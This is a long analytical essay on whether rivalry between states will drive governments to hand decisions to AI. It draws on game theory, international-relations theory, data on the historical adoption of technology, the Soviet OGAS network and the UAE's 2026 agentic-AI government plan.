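# Rivalry between states that hand decisions to AI, and whether it leads to one dominant system

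## The argument that rivalry will make states govern by AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that officials used to do by hand, such as sorting documents, answering enquiries and checking forms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reported in 2026 that 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government. Use is heaviest in internal processes and public services, and lighter in policymaking and oversight, where the stakes are higher. Until recently, the systems mostly supplied information to officials, who then made the decisions. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of government officials sees a shift towards agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out chains of tasks by themselves once a person has set the goal and the limits.

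In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates announced that half of its government would run on agentic AI within two years, in a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *From the UAE* (2026). Two former officials, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, called the plan reckless in *Beware of Government by AI* (2026), but predicted that other governments "will feel pressure to follow suit" because the Emirates present themselves as a digital model for the world. That pressure comes from prestige. In a harsher version of the argument, it comes from power, because states that keep slower human decision-making will fall behind those that don't, and all of them will eventually have to hand decisions over. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes the general point that competitors will cede control to AI because "they cannot afford not to".

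### Degrees of delegation

In this argument, delegating means letting an AI system make, or in effect settle, a decision that an official used to make. Delegation comes in degrees. Suppose a man who has lost his job applies for help with food and rent.

At the lowest degree of delegation, the AI system gives advice. It marks a benefit claim for a closer look, and an official opens the file and decides. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing such a model on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The model picks claims for review, and the department says its staff will decide every one, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The advice still influences who goes through a review, and researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error.

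At the next degree of delegation, the system drafts a decision for an official to approve. It reads the man's payslips and lease, checks them against the rules and writes the letter, which a caseworker reads and sends. FedScoop's *AI can help government work better* (2026), an opinion piece, proposes an "eligibility copilot" like this. How much the caseworker really decides will depend on how much time she has and what the software shows her. The US Department of Veterans Affairs told a congressional hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. A congresswoman answered that cuts to the number of claims examiners had made human control harder to maintain (FedScoop, *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, 2026). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes a subtler case. Disability examiners at the US Social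 Security Administration must work through a program that fixes the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see at each stage, so the program's designers have settled part of the decision before an examiner formally makes it.

When a state acts first and reviews later, it can stop a man's payment months before anyone checks the reasons, and the check may happen only because he complained. Michigan ran its unemployment insurance in roughly this way. Between 2013 and 2015 the state falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud, according to Context's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* (2025). An audit found that 93 per cent of the system's fraud flags were wrong, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* (2026).

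At the highest degree of delegation, the system refuses a claim and no official reviews the decision. Robert Austin's case in Texas in 2022 came close to this. An automated eligibility system turned down his applications for food stamps, emergency cash and his daughter's medical cover while the two of them were living in a car, though they qualified for all three. The Contrarian reports that he rang repeatedly and never reached a person who could explain the refusal; legal-aid lawyers later traced it to the software. As the Michigan and Texas programs show, a government can delegate a great deal to software far cruder than today's agentic AI.

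None of these governments was trying to outdo a foreign power. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states are spending millions on untested AI to scan food-benefit applications because the federal government will penalise them for making too many payment errors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence over their institutions, lists two domestic motives alongside international competition. AI could make administration cheaper and faster, and it could give rulers more control, since software does not build up an independent power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. The spread of AI through welfare offices is therefore weak evidence for the argument from rivalry, because much of it would probably have happened without any rival countries.

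### Why states watch relative power

A person whose neighbour breaks a contract can go to court, but a state has no such recourse against another state. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a central authority, not disorder. Waltz writes in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that under anarchy a state cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy.

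The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* describes Kenneth Waltz's theory, which compares states to firms in a market. Each state has to look after its own survival, and what it can do depends on its capabilities relative to those of other states. A bargain that benefits both sides can therefore still worry one of them. If a trade deal makes one state 10 per cent richer and its rival 20 per cent richer, the first gains wealth but loses power relative to its rival, which may one day spend the difference on weapons.

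Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, showed that even a state with good intentions can threaten others, because many of the steps it takes to make itself safer make them less safe. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. If automated labour becomes the source of economic competitiveness and AI can give one military dominance over another, governments that want only to preserve their position will have to pay attention to how their rivals use AI.

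Scholars have long disputed how tightly anarchy constrains states. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at Chicago, holds that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete", a line that India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) quotes from his article of the same name. Robert Keohane accepted that states are self-interested but argued that institutions and economic ties can broaden what they see as their interests. Alexander Wendt went further, arguing that self-help does not follow from anarchy but is a practice that states created and could replace. Jervis's position is more useful for the question of AI because he treats the pressure anarchy puts on states as something that varies. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent,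 while Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, could not.

### The five premises

Kulveit and colleagues state the argument most directly. Countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may be at a disadvantage against countries willing to give more power to AI, and the gains from moving first push governments to adopt AI early and aggressively. They regard this as a danger, whereas McBride (2025), in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, describes much the same mechanism as an opportunity. McBride argues that the states that best rebuild their bureaucracies around AI and export the result will grow in power, and calls the transformation "inevitable". The argument needs five premises to conclude that rivalry leads to a single dominant system.

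1. Delegation strengthens a state. Its decisions become faster, cheaper or better, and it turns them into wealth or military power.
2. Rivals respond by adopting, because they fear losing relative power.
3. Being early pays, and the lead lasts.
4. Adopters become alike.
5. One system ends up on top.

Someone can accept the first steps of this argument without accepting the rest. McBride thinks early investors gain influence, but describes four different competing models. The United States has the leading AI companies but no clear vision of an AI-run bureaucracy. China has an effective digital state at home and sells parts of it abroad. The European Union has cross-border identity systems and exports its rules, while India offers low-cost open-source tools that any government can adopt. All four could put AI at the centre of administration and remain rivals.

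States that govern by AI could become alike without one system dominating. Nearly every state has a finance ministry, for example, but no finance ministry rules the others. States might adopt similar practices, use the same suppliers, or let the same system decide for several countries, and only the last comes close to domination. One system could also dominate without states becoming alike, if an early adopter outgrew or subdued its rivals before they had copied anything. At the extreme, domination would produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

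An arms race is an alternative to one system becoming dominant. In this arms race, each government delegates more to AI and checks it less in response to its rivals doing the same. The race continues only while no state gets far enough ahead to stop the others from catching up. This creates some tension in the argument, since fast copying by rivals supports the claim that they respond but undermines the claim that the early lead lasts.

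### Delegate or hold back

A small game shows what would have to be true if states "cannot afford not to" delegate decisions to AI. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to delegate or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that delegates alone gains an edge and gets 4. If both delegate, their edges cancel out and each gets 1, because it is left with the errors and weaker human control. If B holds back, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by delegating, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both delegate and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by holding back.

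This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each do better by confessing, so both confess and end up worse off than if neither had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that the dilemma arises whenever each player does best by defecting alone, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Mutual delegation, in which both states defect, is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice.

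The conclusion depends on the order of the payoffs, and governments can get the order wrong. Jervis found a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, compared what would happen if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both built. He concluded that Britain should build, but did not mention the case in which neither country did.

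Three other payoff orderings are at least as plausible for delegation to AI as the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows only one state's payoffs in each because the games are symmetric.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Delegation harms its user | Delegation pays only if the rival also delegates | Delegation is good for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates alone | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
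| Both delegate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | Both delegate | Both hold back | Both hold back, or both delegate | Both delegate |

If delegation harms its user because the AI system makes serious mistakes that officials would have caught, holding back is better whatever the rival does (3 against 1, and 4 against 0). Rivalry then creates no pressure to delegate, and a sensible government would be glad if its rival delegated.

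If delegating is the better choice only when the rival also delegates, the states are in a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who eat well if all of them wait for the stag but go hungry if they wait while another runs after a rabbit. There are two equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both delegate, and which they reach depends on trust. If the payoffs are treated as amounts and *p* is the chance that the rival delegates, holding back is worth 4 − 4*p* on average and delegating is worth 3 − 2*p*, so a state should hold back as long as it puts *p* below one half. If holding back alone means disaster, worth −8 instead of 0, the state should delegate once *p* passes one in ten. This supports Jervis's view that the harm a state would suffer from being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

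*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a game of this sort, which it calls a "trust dilemma". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the same race between two states and lets the payoffs vary. If governments expect little enough harm from losing control of the technology, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they expect enough harm, both pause out of self-interest. At levels in between, either each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, or the leader pauses and the laggard races. The result does not carry over to everyday administration, because a failed superintelligence would ruin both sides, while a botched benefits system mainly harms the country that runs it. It probably does carry over to delegated decisions that could start a war.

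Enthusiasts for AI in government seem to have the remaining column in mind. The states still compete, but both delegate and both are better off, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this ordering of payoffs in each round and shows how an added risk can leave both players worse off than if they had played safe. Over the whole race, two players who always choose the safe option earn 59 each. Two who always choose the unsafe one each earn 68 multiplied by the chance that they avoid a ruinous failure. Once the risk of failure passes about 13 per cent, both would do better to play safe throughout, though the unsafe choice still looks better in every round.

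States are probably in different games in different parts of government. A rival that pays benefit claims in an hour does not threaten a state that takes a week, or gain much relative power over it. A rival whose air defences react in seconds could do both. A government that wrongly believes delegation strengthens its rival will feel the same pressure as one that is right. Real states also choose repeatedly, by degrees, and with several rivals in mind, which gives them chances to reward and punish each other that a single-round game leaves out.

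### Four possible outcomes

Rivalry could lead governments to hand over much the same decisions to AI, each using systems it controls. The balance of power would then look much as it did before. This outcome requires that delegation be useful and that latecomers can catch up.

Of the outcomes the argument could lead to, one dominant system depends on the most conditions. The early gains have to be large, last, and grow into a decisive lead, one big enough for its holder to stop all others from catching up.

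A continuing arms race would follow if delegating decisions to AI gave a state an edge, rivals kept catching up, and the way to regain the edge were always to delegate a little more and check a little less. States' practices might well be similar, but they would not settle, because a government that stopped delegating more would fall behind.

States can agree to limit what they delegate to AI if they would do better by all holding back than by all delegating, and if each has reason to believe the others are complying. The agreement need not cover every kind of decision. Two governments might agree that a person must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, while each remains free to choose how it handles benefit claims.

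## How competition between states speeds the adoption of technology

The claim that rivals will respond to one another by adopting AI depends on a mechanism older than computers. One group adopts a new technology, uses it to produce more or fight better, and spends the gains on more land, capital, people or weapons. Other groups can then copy the technology or lose resources to the first group through trade, bargaining under threat or war. The technology spreads in both cases, because either more groups use it or the groups already using it control more of the world.

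The early gains from adopting a technology can be modest. Suppose two states are equally rich, and one adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2 per cent a year to 3. After ten years it is about 10 per cent richer than its neighbour, a gap the neighbour might reasonably ignore. After fifty years it is 63 per cent richer, and can spend 63 per cent more on arms without taxing at a higher rate.

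In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms and argued that competition makes rivals more alike, because a state that sees another succeed has good reason to copy whatever seems to have brought the success. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, Japan and the main powers of continental Europe copied its general staff, a permanent body of officers that planned wars in peacetime. Britain and the United States held off, which Waltz attributed to their being outside the immediate contest. Under his theory, rulers may copy the wrong thing or refuse to copy at all, but they will tend to suffer for it. Because a general staff is a way of making decisions, adopting one is a closer parallel to handing decisions to AI than adopting a new rifle would be.

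Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety, has applied the same idea to technology in general. Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies whatever their members want, often say that technology only opens a door. Dafoe answered in an interview with 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

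Dafoe describes selection at several levels, one above another. At the lowest level, people can build more or less what they like, but if they want their way of living to last and spread, they need resources and so must compete economically. Military competition limits them further, because for most of history even a century of peace ended with a threat from some neighbour. The environment is the highest level, since a society can beat all its rivals and still fail to sustain itself on its land.

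States usually reform when they foresee that they could lose a war, rather than after losing one. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation, who pointed out that engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. Reforming in anticipation is faster than waiting for defeat but less reliable, because officials can misjudge what a rival is doing. Conquerors have wiped out very few states since 1945, so most of the military pressure on governments today probably works through such forecasts.

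### Japan before and after 1853

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. Japan had guns and cannon at the start. In Dafoe's telling, the regime gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them a stipend not to make guns, and over two centuries the country lost the skill. Historians dispute how much of it was lost, since many local lords kept matchlocks and men who could use them. Still, Japanese weapons fell far behind Western ones, and the samurai kept their place at the top of a feudal society.

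In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived to open Japan to trade. His steamships could move against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return in a year with more ships to finish the negotiations. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, which put a modernising government in power under the emperor. The new government sent people to the West to collect books on every industrial art, and within decades Japan was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

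In this case, fear is easy to identify as the cause. Japan's rulers had rejected the technology for generations and changed their minds when warships appeared off the coast. When a state copies a stronger one, historians usually struggle to tell whether it acted out of fear, out of admiration, or because its own elites stood to gain.

Japan's experience also suggests that geography affects how long a state can go without adopting new technology. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Dafoe, pointed out that the sea protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would never have had two centuries to fall behind. Even under pressure, a state may not adopt the technology. China lost a war to Britain a decade before Perry's voyage to Japan, yet in 1877 Chinese officials bought the country's first railway and tore it up. This is consistent with Dafoe's mechanism, since China went on to lose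 more wars and more territory. But the mechanism doesn't predict how long such losses take to arrive, which a government deciding what to do about AI would want to know.

### The constructivist objection

Many historians and sociologists of technology, known as social constructivists, reject this view. They study how particular people came to build and adopt particular technologies, and they find dead ends, rival designs and inventors who didn't know what they were making. Nobody could have said in advance what a bicycle would look like, for example. At this level of detail, constructivists see people making decisions based on their interests and ideologies, and no independent technological force driving those decisions.

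Critics of the claim that competition leaves states no choice but to adopt a technology also object to it on moral grounds. They argue that people who say "we have no choice" are avoiding responsibility for a choice. In the case of AI, they say that calling its arrival inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. A minister who says that rivals are forcing the government to automate may simply want to cut payroll costs.

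Dafoe replies that the two camps are looking at different scales. Researchers who study a single decision tend to find that people had a choice, while those who study centuries tend to find that choices were constrained. He compares them to scientists studying water. Some explain waves by the wind or by stones people throw in, while others have noticed that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead but can't say why. The first scientists would be wrong to dismiss the Moon just because they had never seen it pull on anything. War is similarly rare in any given place and year, but it has shaped nearly every society over the long run. Dafoe answers the moral complaint by saying that people who want to change history need to know where the system will resist change, so that they can work where their efforts will last.

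Dafoe's reply seems right within its limits. He concedes that military competition has declined and that a more global culture may have changed what gets selected. Wiblin asked whether Britain, with nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, chooses its housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe answered that claims about national security still strongly influence domestic politics. He also gave the example of British electricity, which came from locally controlled power stations until the cost became excessive in wartime and the country moved to a national grid. This example is weaker than Japan, because Britain could have noticed the cost without facing an enemy.

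The argument about AI concerns what governments will do over years or perhaps a few decades, which is a longer period than constructivists usually consider and a shorter one than Dafoe does. A theory in which states either copy their rivals or decline can also fit almost any history if the period is long enough. It would help to have evidence on how much faster states adopt technology when they have more to fear.

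### A model of the pressure to adopt

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad offer the most systematic evidence of this kind. They ask why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Most countries benefit from new technology mainly by adopting it rather than inventing it, since foreign sources account for around 90 per cent or more of the productivity growth they get from technology. The main obstacle is usually domestic opposition. Firms, workers and landowners who would lose from a new technology lobby against it, and governments often give in by imposing bans, granting monopolies or setting impossible safety standards.

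In the model, a government chooses how much to support a new technology, on a scale *s* from 0 to 1. A low value means it actively blocks the technology. Firms offer the government money, votes or other favours to keep the technology out, and consumers offer the same to let it in. Both groups also want the country to be able to stand up to other countries.

The country then has a probability *p* of getting into a dispute with another state. The opponent's strength is equally likely to be any value between −γ and γ, so γ measures how widely strength varies across the world. Each side chooses whether to back down, which lowers its payoff by 1, or escalate. If both escalate, the country's chance of winning depends on how far *s* exceeds the opponent's strength. Losing lowers a side's payoff by 1, and fighting lowers it further whoever wins. A state therefore backs down when its chance of winning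 is too small to justify the losses from fighting. States of similar strength fight, while a much stronger state gets its way without fighting.

More technology therefore helps mainly against opponents of similar strength. A small increase in *s* moves the country ahead of an additional share of possible opponents, equal to the increase divided by 2γ. Because a dispute happens only with probability *p*, each unit of extra support is worth *p*/2γ on average. Milner and Solstad define the competitiveness of the international system as τ = *p*/γ, which rises when disputes become more likely or states become more equal in strength.

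The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

3*V*(*s*) + *g*<sub>f</sub>(*s*) + *g*<sub>c</sub>(*s*)

where *V* is the expected payoff from disputes, *g*<sub>f</sub> is what the technology does to firms and *g*<sub>c</sub> is what it does for consumers. *V* counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all suffer if the country loses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that firms lose *s*² and consumers gain 0.6*s*. With no chance of a dispute, domestic politics alone would lead the government to choose *s* = 0.30, where firms would lose exactly as much from a little more support as consumers would gain. If *p* is 0.4 and γ is 2, so that τ is 0.2, rivalry raises the best choice to 0.45. If strength were half as widely spread, τ would be 0.4 and the government would choose 0.60. Part of the increase comes from firms, which have less reason to fight the technology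 when they also fear losing a dispute.

When states differ widely in strength, a few of them hold much of the world's military and economic resources. Political scientists call this high system concentration. The model therefore implies that states adopt technology faster when concentration is lower, a prediction that Milner and Solstad can test.

### Two centuries of railways, telephones and tractors

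Milner and Solstad tested the prediction on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, electricity and agricultural tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They extended an existing dataset with about 16,000 observations from the years since 1990, and their main analysis uses more than 80,000 observations. Each observation records how much per-person use of one technology grew in one country in one year. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country would not appear technologically backward for sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

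The measure of concentration averages each state's shares of the world's population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. A standard formula turns these averages into a score between 0, when all states are equal, and 1, when one state has everything. In a world of four states with 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent of the resources, the score would be 0.2. If one state had 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, it would be 0.6. The real score has moved between 0.22 and 0.42 since the early nineteenth century.

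As predicted, when concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in the use of a technology rose from 4.26 per cent a year to 5.6 per cent. That shortens the time it takes for use to double from about 16 years to about 12 and a half. The effect was larger than that of a comparable change in how democratic a country was, or of a war or civil war the year before. It grew by about 20 per cent when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, the two technologies least likely to help a country in a dispute, as one would expect if fear of other states speeds adoption.

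The adoption of technology could also have changed the concentration of power among states, rather than the reverse. Milner and Solstad checked this with Granger tests, which measure whether past values of one series help to predict another after accounting for the second series' own past. Past changes in concentration helped to predict adoption over the next one to four years, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. They caution that this establishes an order in time but does not prove a cause.

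Fear of other states seems to have ended a domestic deadlock over railways in Sweden, which makes the causal story more believable. Parliament had refused to pay for railways for more than 25 years. Opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared that industry would weaken them politically. Private attempts to build railways failed in the 1840s. Then, in October 1853, the Crimean War broke out between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and Britain and France later joined. Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications in parliament. The state soon decided to build the main lines itself, under a naval colonel, and by the early 1870s railways took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. The army's interest in moving troops by rail can't explain the timing, because people had known about that use for years.

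### How far the result applies to AI

The study has eighty thousand observations, but concentration has only one value each year for the whole world, so the comparison is effectively between 188 years, and neighbouring years resemble each other. When Milner and Solstad averaged adoption across the world and ran the test on those 188 years, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation, but its estimated effect shrank by about a third once they allowed for the spread of democracy. The relationship held in all of their many other checks, which included controls for the pace of invention, the Cold War and the years just after the world wars. It is probably real, but its exact size is less certain than it appears from the figures.

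The study shows that states in general adopt technology faster when power is more evenly spread. The argument about AI depends on a slightly different claim, that one state adopts because a particular rival has done so, which the study was not designed to show. The nearest evidence is that countries responded more strongly to their neighbours' adoption when power was less concentrated, and adopted slightly faster when neighbours and great powers were raising their military spending.

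Milner and Solstad left out management practices and other ideas because they are harder to count than physical equipment. A change in who makes decisions is also harder to count. By their method, a ministry that buys AI software would count as an adopter whether the software settles cases or only helps officials write letters. Delegation could spread more slowly than the tools that make it possible, because it takes authority away from the people who have it.

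Milner and Solstad themselves think the theory fits less well for cutting-edge technologies and those closely tied to important military systems. Their examples are missile guidance and the equipment used to build chip-making machines. When only a few states have a technology, they can agree to keep it from others, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. A country that wants to adopt the technology may then be unable to. Advanced AI depends on advanced chips, so this exception could apply to much of the competition between states over AI.

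If the theory does apply, when one or two countries hold most of the economic and military power, other states face less pressure to adopt new technology because they have little hope of catching up and less reason to try. People who warn of a race rarely mention this. The further one state pulls ahead through AI, the weaker this reason for others to copy it would become. Most governments might settle for the protection of a stronger state, as many did in the Cold War.

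### Motives that don't need a rival

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states relying on people will fall behind, but they do not test this claim on data. They also give two domestic motives for adopting AI, cheaper administration and more control for rulers, which would apply even without rival states. Rulers would gain control over the population as well as officials, since an automated security service might predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government.

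In the terms of Milner and Solstad's model, these two motives raise the level of support a government would choose even if *p* were zero. Where AI spreads should also depend on the main motive. If it is rivalry, adoption should be heaviest in armed forces and intelligence agencies, and in states with threatening neighbours. If it is efficiency, adoption should be heaviest in offices with large caseloads and high wage bills, in any country. Rulers who want control would start with surveillance and policing, particularly if they fear their own people. The OECD found that its members use AI most in internal processes and public services, which fits efficiency better than rivalry, although the finding offers little evidence about armed forces.

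These motives can also combine. A leader who wants to automate the civil service to save money, or to weaken officials who obstruct him, may persuade parliament more easily by pointing to a foreign threat. In Sweden, the Crimean War gave a better argument to people who already wanted railways.

### The Soviet plan to run an economy by computer

The closest historical test of the argument is probably the Soviet Union's attempt to manage its whole economy through a computer network. The country had a powerful rival, a government that talked constantly about catching up, and excellent mathematicians. Slava Gerovitch, a historian of Soviet science at MIT, tells much of the story in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015).

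The Soviet military adopted computers despite official disapproval of "thinking machines" because it saw the danger of being left behind. In 1950 Soviet writers were attacking cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies, as a capitalist pseudo-science. But that same year the government secretly had two institutions compete to build large computers for military calculations. The winning design, Strela, was ready by 1954. Seven of the machines went into military service, where engineers used them to design the hydrogen bomb and simulate nuclear strikes.

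Soviet attempts to build a nationwide computer network for civilian use all failed. Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and engineer, proposed one in 1959 and was perhaps the first person anywhere to do so, according to Benjamin Peters's *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012). Many more proposals followed, and Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* traces the attempts up to 1989.

Soviet plans for cybernetics worried some officials in Washington. The Communist Party's 1961 programme gave cybernetics a central part in building communism, and Soviet researchers were proposing to connect every enterprise to a network that would process economic information as it came in and optimise the whole economy. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to President Kennedy, wrote that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He warned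 that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be running whole groups of Soviet industries. The administration set up an expert panel. According to Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008), the CIA also created a branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and the branch reported on plans for a "Unified Information Net". The CIA was still following the subject in 1966, when it produced *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965*.

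The most ambitious plan came from Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. Soviet ministries had done little with his earlier proposals. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, his opportunity came at the end of the 1960s, when Soviet leaders learned of ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet. Fear of falling behind therefore got Glushkov a hearing.

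His All-State Automated System, known as OGAS, would have linked some 20,000 large computers at factories and other production sites to hundreds of regional centres and a central processor, according to New East Digital Archive. State plans would still have guided the economy in place of market prices, with computer models to speed up planning and perhaps electronic money, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*. It is hard to say how much decision-making OGAS would have handed to computers, since people would still have set the goals. But a network that matched supplies to needs across the country would in effect have decided much of what ministries then settled by bargaining with each other.

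Glushkov took the OGAS plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, on 1 October 1970. Neither Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, nor Alexei Kosygin, the premier, attended. The meeting left OGAS "neither fully rejected nor approved", according to the Danny Reviews review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation*. The ministries opposed it, as did the Central Statistical Administration and the State Planning Committee, which both expected to lose influence. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, saw it as a threat to his ministry. The party congress of 1971 endorsed only the expansion of local information systems.

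During the 1970s each Soviet ministry built its own computerized information system, incompatible with the others, and used it to protect its position. Gerovitch writes that the Soviet economy produced about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager who wanted to make an ordinary flat iron had to collect more than 60 signatures. So the Soviet Union adopted the technology on a large scale but delegated very few decisions to it.

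Peters blames the failure on infighting between institutions that would not share knowledge or power. American researchers, by contrast, had state money and worked together. He told Gizmodo that neither a shortage of talent, nor censorship, nor the hierarchical state was enough to explain the failure.

OGAS may be an unfair test of Milner and Solstad's theory because the network might not have worked. Lower-level officials distorted the information they sent upwards to make their results look good, and a faster network would have carried the same distortions to Moscow sooner. If OGAS would have failed, the country may have lost little when the ministries turned it down, even though they did so for selfish reasons. A weaker objection is that power was highly concentrated during the Cold War, so under the theory, pressure to adopt should have been fairly weak. This is reasonable for most countries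 in the period, but not for the Soviet Union, which had one rival of comparable strength and worried about it a great deal.

The contrast between the army and the ministries is harder to dismiss, because both belonged to the same state and faced the same rival. Military computers gave the generals something they wanted without taking decisions away from them, while OGAS would have required ministries to give up the information and discretion their power depended on. This also complicates Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the wish for control will encourage governments to adopt AI, since Soviet ministers wanted control too and kept it by blocking the network. A ruler strong enough to override them might have decided differently, and AI that can do officials' work would make them easier to override than they were in 1970.

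American expectations of the Soviet Union show that a state can overestimate how quickly its rival will adopt a technology. Schlesinger thought the Soviet Union might have its new system of production by 1970, but in October of that year Glushkov was still asking for the money to build it. If the United States had rushed to match the Soviet network in 1962, it would have been copying a system that existed only as a proposal.

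## Whether handing decisions to AI makes a state stronger

When Arthur Schlesinger warned in 1962 about a Soviet computer network, he assumed it would make the Soviet Union stronger. The country never built the network, so his assumption was never tested. The first premise of the argument about AI, that delegating decisions strengthens a state, is easier to check because enough governments have now used AI or simpler software in civil administration to allow a rough test.

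AI could make an administration's decisions faster, more accurate or cheaper, or help it find and correct its mistakes, but a state may get some of these gains without the others. Suppose ten caseworkers each decide 100 benefit claims a month, and one claim in twenty depends on a rule about lodgers. If one caseworker misreads the rule, the office gets 5 claims wrong each month. If a program decides all 1,000 claims and its designers have misread the rule, the office gets 50 wrong each month, and 600 if nobody notices for a year. Once the mistake is found, however, the designers can correct every future decision with one change, while a manager has to find and retrain each mistaken caseworker. How much a state gains from automation therefore depends heavily on how soon it discovers its mistakes.

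### The Emirates' plan

In April 2026 the Emirati prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced the two-year plan to put half of the government on agentic AI, writing that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". He said the government would judge performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI in redesigning its work, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who called the plan reckless, object that speed of adoption is "a vendor's metric". They don't mention quality of implementation, which is the most important of the three criteria, though also the hardest to measure. In May the cabinet said that teams would set their own targets and indicators for efficiency and productivity, according to Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026).

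That month, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge, argued to 400 senior officials that AI frees people from routine work and that a more productive civil service would help the country reach its target of a 3 trillion dirham economy by 2031. According to WAM (2026), the state news agency, the plan aims to make complex decisions ten times faster, improve their accuracy and quality by 100 per cent, and train all 80,000 federal employees to do the work of 800,000. Al Gergawi cited studies that found productivity gains of more than 40 per cent in some sectors, but a 40 per cent gain would let 80,000 people do the work of only 112,000.

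In November the cabinet approved a full strategy, with targets to cut the time that operations take by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90 per cent, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The meaning of the accuracy target is unclear. An office that gets 80 per cent of its decisions right cannot get 90 per cent more of them right, since that would come to 152 per cent. The target may mean 90 per cent fewer errors, which would take the same office from 20 wrong decisions in every 100 to 2. To show that it had achieved this, the government would need to know how many decisions it gets wrong now, and the announced strategy does not include that figure.

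Some offices have set higher targets. Zawya reported that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75 per cent of its operations and services, and the Presidential Court 75 per cent of its services. Both will give awards for the three best AI agents built by their staff. The ministry was already running about 140 AI assistants in May. The government also ties AI training to promotion and performance reviews, which gives ambitious officials more reason to adopt AI than to report that it doesn't work.

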